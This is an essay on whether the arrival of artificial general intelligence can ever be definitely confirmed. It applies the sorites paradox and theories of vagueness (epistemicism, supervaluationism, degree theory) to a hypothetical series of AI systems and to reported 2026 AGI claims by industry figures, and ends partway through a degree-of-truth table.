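# Can the question "has AGI arrived?" ever receive a definite yes? Vagueness, benchmarks and expert panels

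## What would count as a definite yes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. Unlike a program that can beat any human at chess but do nothing else, an AGI could also draft a contract, plan a journey and learn a new trade. In the 1990s, a few researchers championed the idea and others took them for cranks, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in *Scientific American*. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and the term has influenced trillions of dollars of investment.

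Nobody has found the point at which a system would become an AGI. New models improve on old ones in small steps, and no step seems large enough to turn a system that is not AGI into one that is. Words like "bald" and "heap" have the same problem, which philosophers call vagueness and have studied since antiquity. Their work bears on whether "has AGI arrived?" can ever receive a definite yes, a question that became actively disputed in September 2026.

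### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer and do long stretches of professional work on its own. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to a *New Stack* report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

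Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He also guessed that in a couple of years people would place the creation of AGI at "about this time", and perhaps with this very model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI itself was more careful. Its launch materials make no formal claim that it has reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

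Brockman gave more of his reasoning in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after it. He said that he and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He said people have their own definitions, and described AGI as "almost this blurry thing". He thought the first AGI might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, and that somewhere in that stretch "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

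Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly within days of the launch, declaring that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had already said in March that the field had achieved AGI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he pointed to the popularity of AI agents that time. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to treat their judgement with care but does not make them wrong.

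A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The paper quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and traces the remark to the Stratechery interview. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, places it at the press briefing instead, after reporters had pressed Brockman. Brockman's wording in the interview is more guarded. The Society added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed.

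Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because she saw no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it doesn't support a no any more than a yes. Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

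### What makes a word vague

Anyone can check the sentence "Mary has 11 siblings" by counting, but even after the count it may be unclear whether "Mary has many siblings" is true. The example comes from *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A vague predicate is a word such as "heap" or "tall" that has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. A borderline case is a thing to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A man 1.8 metres in height is a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him to the millimetre would not settle whether he is tall.

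Vague words also seem to follow a rule called tolerance, under which a very small difference never changes whether the word applies. Removing one grain does not turn a heap into something else, and nobody stops being a child overnight. But applying the rule to "child" one day at a time, some thirty-six thousand times, leads to the conclusion that a hundred-year-old is a child. This puzzle is behind the heap argument in the next section.

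Many cases are doubtful only because nobody has investigated them thoroughly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She calculates his body mass index (his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in metres), and a value over 30 would count him as obese. Some boys remain doubtful cases after this calculation. She could then try a weight-for-height chart, but such charts ignore the ratio of fat to muscle and the size of the bones. If some further method could settle the question, the boy is a borderline case only relative to the methods she has tried. If no possible method could settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, which suggests that the problem lies in the concept of obesity rather than in the measurements.

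The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this the mark of vagueness in a 1902 dictionary entry. He called a proposition vague when there are possible situations that the speaker would neither definitely have included nor definitely have ruled out. He said this uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the person interpreting the words is ignorant. More facts about the thing cannot settle such a case, because nobody's use of the word ever covered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we should expect this with unfamiliar cases, since people leave their criteria undeveloped until they need to decide something. Before this decade, hardly anyone needed to classify a machine that can do professional desk work but may still, if Walsh is right, do worse than an eight-year-old at other tasks.

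Some of the disagreement over Astra comes from ignorance of the facts, and inquiry can reduce it. Testing can show whether the model fails at things children can do. Inquiry can also clarify which system did what. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and some readers may have credited Astra with it. The AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. But even if two people agreed on every task Astra can do, every failure, how long each took and with what help, they could still disagree about whether Astra is an AGI. That disagreement would be about the meaning of the word, and more testing would not resolve it.

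People can be too quick to call a question vague. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that nobody should ever close an inquiry by calling a question indeterminate. That is too strong for "heap", where nobody can say what further discovery would help, but it is a fair warning for "AGI". Someone may yet find a similarly clear boundary for general intelligence, and a person who had dismissed the question would not be looking for it.

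Vagueness is also different from ambiguity, which is one word having several distinct meanings. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring of any age, or it can mean a young person. A speaker can clear up that ambiguity by saying which one she meant, but this doesn't clear up the vagueness of "young person". If she announces that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, her listeners will understand that she is adjusting the word's meaning for a special purpose and has not discovered where childhood ends. Égré instead counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival meanings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas those of "bat" are far apart. The two accounts differ more over terminology than substance. Here "ambiguity" refers only to meanings that are far apart, as when one person uses "AGI" for a system with broad abilities and another uses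 it for a system that surpasses all humans. The term may well be both ambiguous and vague, as most words are.

Breadth of meaning is something else again. "Child" covers girls and boys, and that alone leaves no child in doubt. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and is perfectly exact. In the same way "AGI" might cover chatbots, robots and designs that nobody has thought of, and that variety would not by itself blur its edge. (The "general" in the name describes the range of a system's abilities, which is a separate matter from the range of things the name covers.)

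Philosophers differ on what a person should believe about a case she accepts is borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that anyone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" also concedes that she does not know it to be seaworthy, and that two people who find they have been arguing over an absolute borderline case should both become agnostic. Égré is more permissive. He says that individuals can set the criteria and the cut-off of a vague word differently, and that their disagreement can be legitimate. He also cites the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1907 called questions about such words badly put if they demand a yes or a no.

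Brockman's "for me personally" fits the permissive view, but that view faces an objection. If calling a borderline case "seaworthy" were only one acceptable way of talking, like spelling "judgment" without the extra "e", then speakers who learned that the case was borderline should stay as confident as before. In practice they back down, which they don't do when they learn that a word has a second spelling. This suggests that they had been claiming more than a personal usage. A reader who hears that a company's president thinks "we're there" will take him to be describing the machine, and only secondarily how he uses the word.

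### A clear case, a sharp boundary, a binding verdict

A "definite yes" can mean more than one thing, and the September quarrel ran the meanings together.

A definite yes can mean that some system is a clear case of AGI, so that the term applies wherever one reasonably draws the boundary. A man with no hair on his head is clearly bald, and we can say so without knowing how many hairs a man can have and still be bald.

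A definite yes can also require a sharp boundary, a point in an ordered series where the word applies to one member but not to its neighbour. If the models since GPT-4 were ranked by ability and such a boundary for AGI fell within the ranking, one model would be the first in it to count as AGI, and its completion would have a date. Nobody can say how many hairs mark the boundary for "bald", though some philosophers hold that an exact number exists and is unknowable. Even a sharp boundary does not guarantee a yes. "Older than 130" has an exact boundary, but no known person has lived that long.

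Finally, a definite yes can mean a binding verdict, an answer that parties have agreed or are obliged to accept because a named procedure produced it. For example, an insurance policy might pay for a wig once a named doctor certifies that the policyholder is bald. The insurer must then pay even in the most borderline case, but the certificate doesn't show that the baldness began on the day she signed it.

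"Recession" works the same way, with more at stake. By the last months of 2008 the United States was in a recession by any reasonable standard, but it was much less clear when the recession had begun. In December 2008 a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose dates most American economists accept by custom, announced that it had started in December 2007. That announcement settled any bet on the committee's date, whether or not the economy had crossed any line in December 2007. Other procedures can give different answers. In the first half of 2022, early official estimates showed American output falling for two quarters in a row, which is the popular rule of thumb for a recession, but the committee did not declare one. A bet that used the rule of thumb would have paid the opposite side from a bet that used the committee's decision.

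Separating these senses makes the September remarks easier to assess. "We're there" is a claim that AGI exists, and it needs no date. The natural support for it would be a system that counts as AGI wherever the line could reasonably be drawn. Informed people such as Walsh looked at the same launch and disagreed, which is some evidence, though not proof, that Astra was not yet such a system. Brockman's guess about how people will look back is a claim about dating. If "AGI" has no sharp boundary, "about this time" may be as exact as a true answer can get, and there is no first AGI model to name. Huang's two announcements are hard to reconcile with a single sharp boundary if each was meant to mark the moment of arrival, because AGI could arrive only once. Both could be acceptable uses of a vague word during a long borderline period, or he may have meant different things in March and September.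 The contractual trigger was a matter of binding verdicts, and by Brockman's account that use of the term has lapsed.

The AGI Society's complaint is also stronger against some of these claims than others. Someone can call a hairless man bald without stating a threshold for baldness, and if Astra were as clear a case of AGI, the missing definition would hardly matter. But a speaker does need to state a threshold if he names the first AGI or wants others to act on his announcement. The following sections test each sense of a definite yes in turn, starting with whether general intelligence has the small steps that the heap argument requires.

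## Does the heap argument apply to general intelligence?

Philosophers usually credit the heap argument to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC. They call it the sorites, from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap (*Sorites Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Diogenes Laertius's collection of philosophers' lives, *Vitae philosophorum*, lists it among the arguments that Eubulides posed as questions.

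The ancients usually treated the heap argument as a game for two players, and Bobzien (2002), in *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, reconstructs a round. The questioner asks whether one grain of wheat makes a heap, and the respondent says no. The questioner then asks about two grains, then three. If the respondent ever switches to yes, he implies that a single grain can turn something into a heap, and if he never does, he denies that 10,000 grains make a heap. Both conclusions are absurd. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus advised respondents to stop answering well before the grains obviously made a heap. Carneades, a later critic, compared this silence to sleep and said that somebody would wake Chrysippus and carry on with the questions.

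The game works with machines as well as with wheat. Imagine a list of 1,000 small tasks that people can do, such as finding the error in an invoice or planning a train journey with two changes, and 1,001 AI systems numbered from 0 to 1,000. System *k* can do only the first *k* tasks on the list, so system 0 can do none of them and each later system can do exactly one more than the system before it.

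System 0 is plainly not an AGI, and one more small task never seems to matter. If a system that completes 612 tasks is not an AGI, it is hard to believe that learning to check invoices would make it one. But repeating this reasoning a thousand times leads to the conclusion that system 1,000, which can do everything on the list, is not an AGI either.

### The argument in symbols

Let A(k) mean "system k is an AGI". The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". The conditional form of the argument has a separate premise for every step:

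- ¬A(0)
- ¬A(0) → ¬A(1)
- ¬A(1) → ¬A(2)
- … and so on, up to ¬A(999) → ¬A(1000)
- Therefore ¬A(1000)

System 0 is not an AGI. If system 0 is not an AGI, then system 1 is not; if system 1 is not, then system 2 is not; and so on to the last system. The argument uses only one rule of logic, applied a thousand times, which takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

The inductive form replaces the thousand steps with one general premise. The sign ∀k means "for every k":

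- ¬A(0)
- ∀k (¬A(k) → ¬A(k+1))
- Therefore ∀k ¬A(k)

If System 0 is not an AGI, and whenever a system is not an AGI the next one isn't either, then no system in the series is an AGI. The second premise is the tolerance rule applied to "AGI". Mathematicians use the same reasoning to prove statements about all whole numbers, so rejecting it would mean giving up a standard method of proof.

The line-drawing form takes both ends of the series as given and draws the opposite conclusion. Here ∃k means "there is a k such that", and ∧ means "and":

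- ¬A(0)
- A(1000)
- Therefore ∃k (¬A(k) ∧ A(k+1))

If system 0 is not an AGI and system 1,000 is, then some system in the series is the first AGI, and the sharp boundary would fall between it and the system just before it. The logic looks faultless, yet hardly anyone would believe that task 613 made the difference. Beall describes this conflict in *Vague Intensions*: "Utility demands cutoffs; Tolerance prohibits cutoffs." By utility he means that vague words mark real differences in the world, which is why people can't stop using them.

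Someone might try to escape by doubting the tolerance rule, since perhaps a single task can sometimes matter. Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, shows that the trouble comes back without it. His version starts from the premise that the series has no sharp boundary:

- ¬∃k (¬A(k) ∧ A(k+1))

The premise is that no system that isn't an AGI comes immediately before one that is. Suppose system 1 were an AGI. Then the boundary would fall between systems 0 and 1, which the premise rules out. So system 1 is not an AGI, and the same reasoning applies to system 2 and all the others. Wright thinks that tolerance needs an argument, whereas the absence of a sharp boundary looks like a plain statement of what vagueness is. Most theorists believe these arguments are flawed, but they disagree about which premise to reject.

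All these arguments also work in reverse. Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* describes a rich woman who loses one dollar at a time. Losing a single dollar never makes her poor, so she is apparently still rich when she has nothing. Similarly, if system 1,000 is an AGI and taking away one task never matters, system 0 is an AGI, although it can't do anything on the list. The step used here, A(k+1) → A(k), is logically equivalent to the step used on the way up, because if no system that falls short has an AGI as its successor, then every AGI with a predecessor has an AGI as its predecessor. Anyone who accepts all the steps going up has therefore accepted them going down, and which absurd conclusion she reaches depends only on where she starts.

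The "forced march" version of the heap argument is about speakers rather than systems. Åkerman (2013), in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence*, credits the name to Terence Horgan. An experimenter takes a competent speaker through the series and makes her say whether the word applies to each item. At some point she will switch her answer. On another run, or starting from the other end, she will probably switch somewhere else, though never among the clear cases. Some philosophers conclude that the boundary of a vague word lies wherever a given speaker switches. Åkerman objects that this assumes what it needs to prove, because the switch shows how she used the word, and two people can use a word differently even when it is true of the same things for both.

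Reporters question AI companies in a similar way, but more slowly, asking at each launch whether the new model is AGI. Brockman's reply that AGI had become a "spiritual concept" is a little like Chrysippus's silence in response to the heap argument.

### Is this a genuine sorites series?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a heap argument. It needs a finite series, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end but not at the other. A series of ages easily meets these conditions for "old", but they are harder to meet for "AGI".

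Whether a system is an AGI may not depend on how many tasks it completes. Two systems might each complete 700 tasks, but one of them might fail every task that involves learning something new. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that phrases such as "human-level intelligence" have no fixed reference point, because people differ so much and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a way to combine abilities into one score. If that is right, no count of tasks could rank all possible AI systems.

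But the argument needs only one well-ordered series, and the 1,001 imaginary systems were designed to form one. Each keeps all its predecessor's abilities, so you can tell from its number which abilities on the list it has. The series also meets Wright's requirement that a later system never be a better example of a non-AGI than the one before it. Actual models could easily break this rule, for instance if a new release improved at coding but got worse at conversation. A ranking of the models since GPT-4 might therefore not be a sorites series.

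The heap argument can arise along each dimension of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" separates the depth of a system's performance from its breadth. The 1,001 systems differ in breadth. A second series could keep all the tasks and vary depth, starting with a system that fails every attempt and raising the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point at a time. Nobody would find the boundary in that series either. Whether "AGI" combines several such dimensions is a separate question.

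The steps in the imaginary series are small by design, provided that each added task really is small. If one task were "learn any trade from a manual", adding it would be a huge step, and someone could sensibly say that it made the system generally intelligent. Real models are released months apart, and the improvements between them can be large. But developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints usually differ much less than successive releases do. The jumps between public models therefore partly reflect how often companies choose to publish.

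A tiny step can still be decisive for someone's purposes. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, gives the example "are enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes" and notes that you can't always tell from the wording whether a phrase will produce the paradox. If Smith has bet that he can supply exactly 10,000 grains, a single grain can decide the bet. Likewise, if a contract paid out at 900 tasks, the 900th task would be worth a lot of money, but the ordinary meaning of "AGI" wouldn't change.

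The lower end of the series is safe, but the upper end is easier to dispute. A critic could call system 1,000 a bundle of a thousand tricks and say that a general intelligence must also cope with tasks that are not on anybody's list. She might also demand a body, or real understanding. Agreement about what a machine does won't necessarily settle this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recalls that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

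Most such objections only make the series longer. If the critic wants a system that learns new tasks, we can add systems that learn them a little faster or with a little less help, until she accepts one as an AGI. The argument then applies to her stricter standard. For someone who holds that no machine could be an AGI, whatever it did, nothing in the series counts as one, so it isn't a sorites series. She may be right, but she needs a reason that doesn't depend on the small steps.

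A weaker version of the condition requires only that the word *appear* to apply at one end of the series and *appear* not to apply at the other. *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (Dinis, 2017) attributes this version to Jonathan Barnes. By that standard, the series produces a puzzle for everyone to whom system 1,000 looks like an AGI, which is probably most people who use the term.

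### What if ability jumps?

Progress might not come in small steps. Suppose that during training a system suddenly learned how to learn, and went from being able to do 300 tasks to 900. The natural place to draw the line would be between those two levels, where there would be no systems to argue about.

Pagin's *Vagueness and domain restriction* makes this idea precise. A word has a "central gap" if an empty stretch of the scale separates the things under discussion that it applies to from those it doesn't. The stretch must be larger than the differences that are too small to affect whether the word applies. In a room containing only jockeys and basketball players, "tall" would probably cause no trouble. Even if you accept that a millimetre never matters, you can't reason millimetre by millimetre from the jockeys to the basketball players, because nobody in the room is of middling height.

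A stronger version of the objection is that nature might give "AGI" a clear boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nature helps to fix the meaning of a word like "thin", but allows that it sometimes does so for other words, possibly including the names of natural kinds. For example, chemists found that gold atoms have 79 protons, which gives "gold" a much clearer boundary than colour and weight did. "AGI" might get a boundary in the same way if general intelligence turned out to depend on one mechanism that a system either has or lacks, but nobody has found such a mechanism.

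The usual reply is that a fast change is still a series of small ones. A lorry can tip out a tonne of sand in ten seconds, and the result is certainly a heap, but no single grain made it one. If developers had saved the model more often during its sudden improvement, they might have found versions that completed 450 tasks, then 451. This reply works against most jumps, but it assumes that the intermediate stages existed. In principle, a single adjustment in training might take a system from 300 tasks to 900 with nothing in between. Even then, someone could later train a system that completes 600, which would fill Pagin's gap and bring back the old question.

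The jump would also have to cross the range where people disagree. If reasonable people disagree about whether a system that can do between 350 and 950 tasks is generally intelligent, going from 300 tasks to 400 helps very little, however quickly it happens.

Still, I think the objection deserves more credit than the reply gives it.

If every system before a certain date completed at most 300 tasks and every later one at least 900, people would date AGI to that jump with little argument. The word would still be vague, but one of the systems actually built would be the undisputed first AGI. Such a jump doesn't seem to have happened so far, and Brockman said so too.

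### "Only slightly better than the last model"

Without such a jump, a sceptic can always say that the newest model is only slightly better than the last one, and that the last one was not an AGI. This argument can be sensible when used once. If the old model was nowhere near the disputed region and the new one is barely different, the new one is very likely not an AGI either.

A reviewer can go wrong by basing each verdict on the one before. Suppose she compares each system in the series only with its predecessor and never sees enough difference to change her verdict. She correctly judges that systems 1 and 2 are not AGI, but she gives the same verdict on system 1,000, which can do everything on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dorothy Edgington on everyday versions of this mistake, such as the dieter who thinks one more chocolate never makes a difference to his weight.

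Fallacy Files' *The Fallacy of the Heap* distinguishes two bad conclusions that people draw from a series of insignificant changes. The first is that the two ends don't differ, which here would mean that an AGI is no different from a system that can do nothing. The second is that one of the ends doesn't exist, which would mean that there could be no such thing as an AGI. Neither conclusion follows because, as Dinis observes, words like "heap" tolerate small changes but not large ones, and small changes can add up to large ones. Each step in the series adds 0.1% of the list, so five hundred steps add half of it.

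A few philosophers accept the argument's conclusion that there are no heaps and no rich people. A sceptic about AGI could agree with them, but her objection would then apply to heaps and rich people as much as to AGI.

The reviewer's method fails even if AGI never arrives. A reviewer using it would reject both a system that fell far short and one that was an AGI by any reasonable standard, so the rejection is not evidence about either. The reverse method is just as bad, because an enthusiast who calls each model an AGI on the grounds that it is only slightly worse than the next could end up calling a pocket calculator an AGI. Walsh's prediction that Astra would fail at things a child can do is a much better kind of objection because it is about what the machine can do.

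## Where do theories of vagueness put the line?

Something in the heap argument must be wrong, unless there are no heaps. Philosophers have variously blamed a single step, the general premise, the logic that joins the steps, and the vague word itself. These diagnoses differ on whether the series of 1,001 systems contains a first AGI and, if it does, where that system comes in the series.

To compare the theories, suppose that no competent speaker would call a system an AGI if it could do fewer than 700 of the 1,000 tasks, that every competent speaker would call it one if it could do at least 950, and that people hesitate or disagree in between. The numbers are invented, and in real life the two limits would also be blurred, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

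### A hidden boundary

Epistemicists believe that "AGI" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. The view's best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson's *Précis of "Vagueness"* states the central claim that even a statement about a borderline case is true or false, although nobody could discover which.

If there is a sharp boundary between AGI and non-AGI, exactly one of the thousand steps in the heap argument is false. If system 812 is the first AGI, for example, the premise "if system 811 is not an AGI, then system 812 is not" is false, and the other 999 are true. On this view, Brockman's "we're there" was either true or false when he said it. AGI could have arrived in the middle of a training run without anyone being able to know.

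Few people at first believe epistemicism, the view that a vague term has a sharp boundary we can't know. Its main attraction is that it keeps ordinary logic, including bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Williamson also argues that denying bivalence leads to a contradiction. Suppose that neither "system 825 is an AGI" nor "system 825 is not an AGI" is true. Calling a sentence true seems to amount to asserting it, so if the first sentence isn't true, system 825 isn't an AGI. But then the second sentence is true, which contradicts the supposition.

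Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, answers that someone who believes in sentences without a truth-value can resist this. She can accept that whenever a sentence is true, so is the claim that it is true, and vice versa. But she needn't accept that the two always have the same truth-value, because when a sentence has no truth-value, the claim that it is true is false. Wright also thinks that both sides have misunderstood borderline cases. On his view, a borderline case is one that has been left open, which is compatible with either answer, so two competent judges can give different verdicts on system 825 without either being mistaken.

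Sorensen argues for hidden boundaries by applying a heap argument to heap arguments themselves. In a series of men, each taller than the last by the same amount, the premise is that the next man after a short man is always short too. This is obviously false if the steps are ten thousand millimetres. If it is false for steps of *n* millimetres, it is presumably also false for steps of *n* − 1, and so on down to steps of one millimetre. One millimetre can therefore separate a short man from one who isn't short. Anyone who wants to stop the argument partway seems to need an exact step size at which the premise becomes true, which would be another sharp boundary.

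Wright replies that this is a problem only for people who think vague words are tolerant of small changes. Many opponents of epistemicism reject the tolerance rule for their own reasons, some of which appear below.

Epistemicists also need to explain why nobody could ever discover the boundary. Williamson's explanation relies on margins for error. Imagine estimating the size of a football crowd by eye. If 20,003 people are present, you may know that there are more than 10,000, but you can't know by looking that there are more than 20,000. You would have made the same guess if there had been 19,997, so if you were right it was by luck. Knowledge requires that you would also have been right in cases very like the actual one. Applied to the series, with K for "somebody knows that", the principle is:

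- K A(k) → A(k−1)

If somebody knows that system *k* is an AGI, then system *k* − 1 is an AGI too. With the boundary at 812, nobody can know that system 812 is an AGI, because system 811 isn't one. The lowest system anybody could know to be an AGI is number 813, and it would be higher if the margin were wider than one task. The principle doesn't restart the heap argument, because it establishes only that system *k* − 1 is an AGI. To go down another step, somebody would have to *know* that it is, and the principle doesn't guarantee that.

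Unlike in the crowd example, we know exactly how many tasks each system can do, but Williamson thinks we have only inexact knowledge of what the word means. The boundary depends on how all the word's speakers are disposed to use it, and nobody can survey those dispositions or calculate the boundary from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to long-range weather forecasting, where the flap of a butterfly's wings can matter. If some people had used "AGI" slightly more strictly, the boundary might have been at 815. Someone who calls system 812 an AGI would probably still have done so, and would have been wrong.

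It is hard to see how such loose usage could make 812 the cutoff rather than 813. Most speakers shown system 825 would be as unwilling to say that it is an AGI as to say that it isn't, yet epistemicists hold that one of those answers is true. Williamson replies that no theorist can calculate meanings from facts about use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. Where usage is evenly balanced, he treats falsity as the default, because a sentence is false if nothing makes it true, so system 825 would not be an AGI. But suppose people had coined a word for machines that fall short of general intelligence and were equally hesitant about applying it to system 825. The same default would make that description false too, which suggests that system 825 *is* an AGI. Williamson therefore needs a reason to favour one of the two words.

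Other critics say that hidden boundaries don't fit the attitudes people can sensibly have. The philosopher Nicholas Smith denies that we can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field denies that a rational man could fear that he has just passed the threshold into being old. It would be similarly strange for an engineer to fear that task 812 will make her system an AGI, though she might well fear that tonight's training run will produce something dangerous. Epistemicists reply that if you bet against each step in turn being the boundary, you must lose one of the bets, even if you can't tell which. If you won them all, the series could never get from a system that isn't an AGI to one that is.

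### Many permissible boundaries

Supervaluationists think there is no hidden line. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that speakers could fix in many ways. Each permissible way of making a vague word exact is called a precisification. A sentence is super-true if it is true on every precisification, and super-false if false on every one. Fine equates truth with super-truth, as does Rosanna Keefe, another leading supervaluationist. On this view, a sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others is neither true nor false.

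With the numbers above, "AGI" has 251 permissible cut-offs, from 700 tasks to 950. Under each cut-off, a system is an AGI if it can do at least that many tasks.

- Systems 950 to 1,000 pass every cut-off, so "system k is an AGI" is super-true of them.
- Systems 0 to 699 fail every cut-off, so it is super-false of them.
- Systems 700 to 949 pass some cut-offs and fail others, so it is neither. System 825, for example, passes 126 of the 251.

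The sentence "some system is the first AGI" is super-true, because there is a first AGI on every cut-off. If the cut-off is 700, system 700 is the first, and if it is 701, system 701 is. But no particular system is super-truly the first. "System 812 is the first AGI" is true on one cut-off and false on the other 250, and the same goes for every other candidate.

This also explains what is wrong with the heap argument. The step from system 811 to system 812 fails only if the cut-off is exactly 812, so that step is neither true nor false. No individual step is super-false. But the general premise, that one more task never turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is, fails whichever cut-off we choose, so it is super-false.

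Fine prefers this theory mainly because it respects logical connections between borderline cases, which he calls penumbral connections. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false. Similarly, systems 800 and 825 are both borderline, but "system 800 is an AGI and system 825 is not" is false under every permissible cut-off, because system 825 can do everything system 800 can and 25 more tasks.

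But if someone tells you that there is a first AGI, you will naturally ask which one it is. The supervaluationist has to say that no system is truly it, and then it can sound as if he is taking back what he said. His defence is to distinguish two claims:

- It is true that some system is the first AGI.
- There is some system of which it is true that it is the first AGI.

He accepts only the first claim, and says that only the second would amount to a sharp boundary. Fine compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John went to the river bank but not to the bank that keeps his money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", although each half is true on only one. Keefe admits that such results are counterintuitive, but accepts them because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

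Graff doubts that supervaluationists weigh our intuitions fairly. They want credit for respecting our intuitions about pink and red, but they give less weight to the equally strong intuition that if it is true that "there is one", then "which one?" has a correct answer. She also thinks that Fine fails to explain why the general premise seemed true. He suggests that the place where it fails looks arbitrary, as with the straw that breaks the camel's back, but nobody is tempted to believe that one more straw never makes a difference to a camel.

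Williamson's more technical objection starts from the sentence "System 825 is an AGI or it isn't", which is super-true. If truth is super-truth, and asserting something is equivalent to calling it true, then one half of that sentence must be super-true, so system 825 is not a borderline case after all. Supervaluationists usually respond by giving up the equivalence. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) instead gives up the claim that borderline sentences are neither true nor false. Williamson had anticipated that move and argued that it turns supervaluationism into his own epistemic view, but the paper denies that it does.

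Fine has since changed his mind. In work published in 2020, he argues that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. Someone who judges the whole series must suspend judgement about some system, but it needn't be any particular one. On this view, System 825 is a borderline AGI only in relation to the other systems in the series.

### Degrees of truth

On the theories so far, being an AGI is all or nothing once the word has an exact meaning. Degree theorists think that truth itself comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, was an early advocate. Let "system k is an AGI" have degree 0 up to system 700, rise evenly, and reach 1 at system 950. Writing v for the degree of truth:

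- v(A(k)) = (k − 700) / 250, for k from 700 to 950

System 825 is an AGI to degree 0.5, and each further task in this range adds 1/250, or 0.004. The other thing we need is a rule for "if … then" sentences, and the usual choice comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If the second part is at least as true as the first, the whole sentence is completely true. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by the difference between them:

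- v(P → Q) = min(1, 1 − v(P) + v(Q))

The downward version of the heap argument starts from a clear AGI and removes one task at a time. "If system 950 is an AGI, then system 949 is" has degree 1 − 1 + 0.996 = 0.996. Every other downward step in the range has the same degree, because neighbours always differ by 0.004. So do the upward steps from "not an AGI" to "not an AGI". Degree theorists usually treat a general claim as only as true as its least true instance, so the general premise also has degree 0.996. People may believe it because it is very nearly true.

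The losses then add up as the argument is repeated:

| Tasks removed from system 950 | System reached | Degree to which it is an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 1 |
| 1 | 949 | 0.996 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.8 |
| 125 | 825 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 750 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 700 | 0 |

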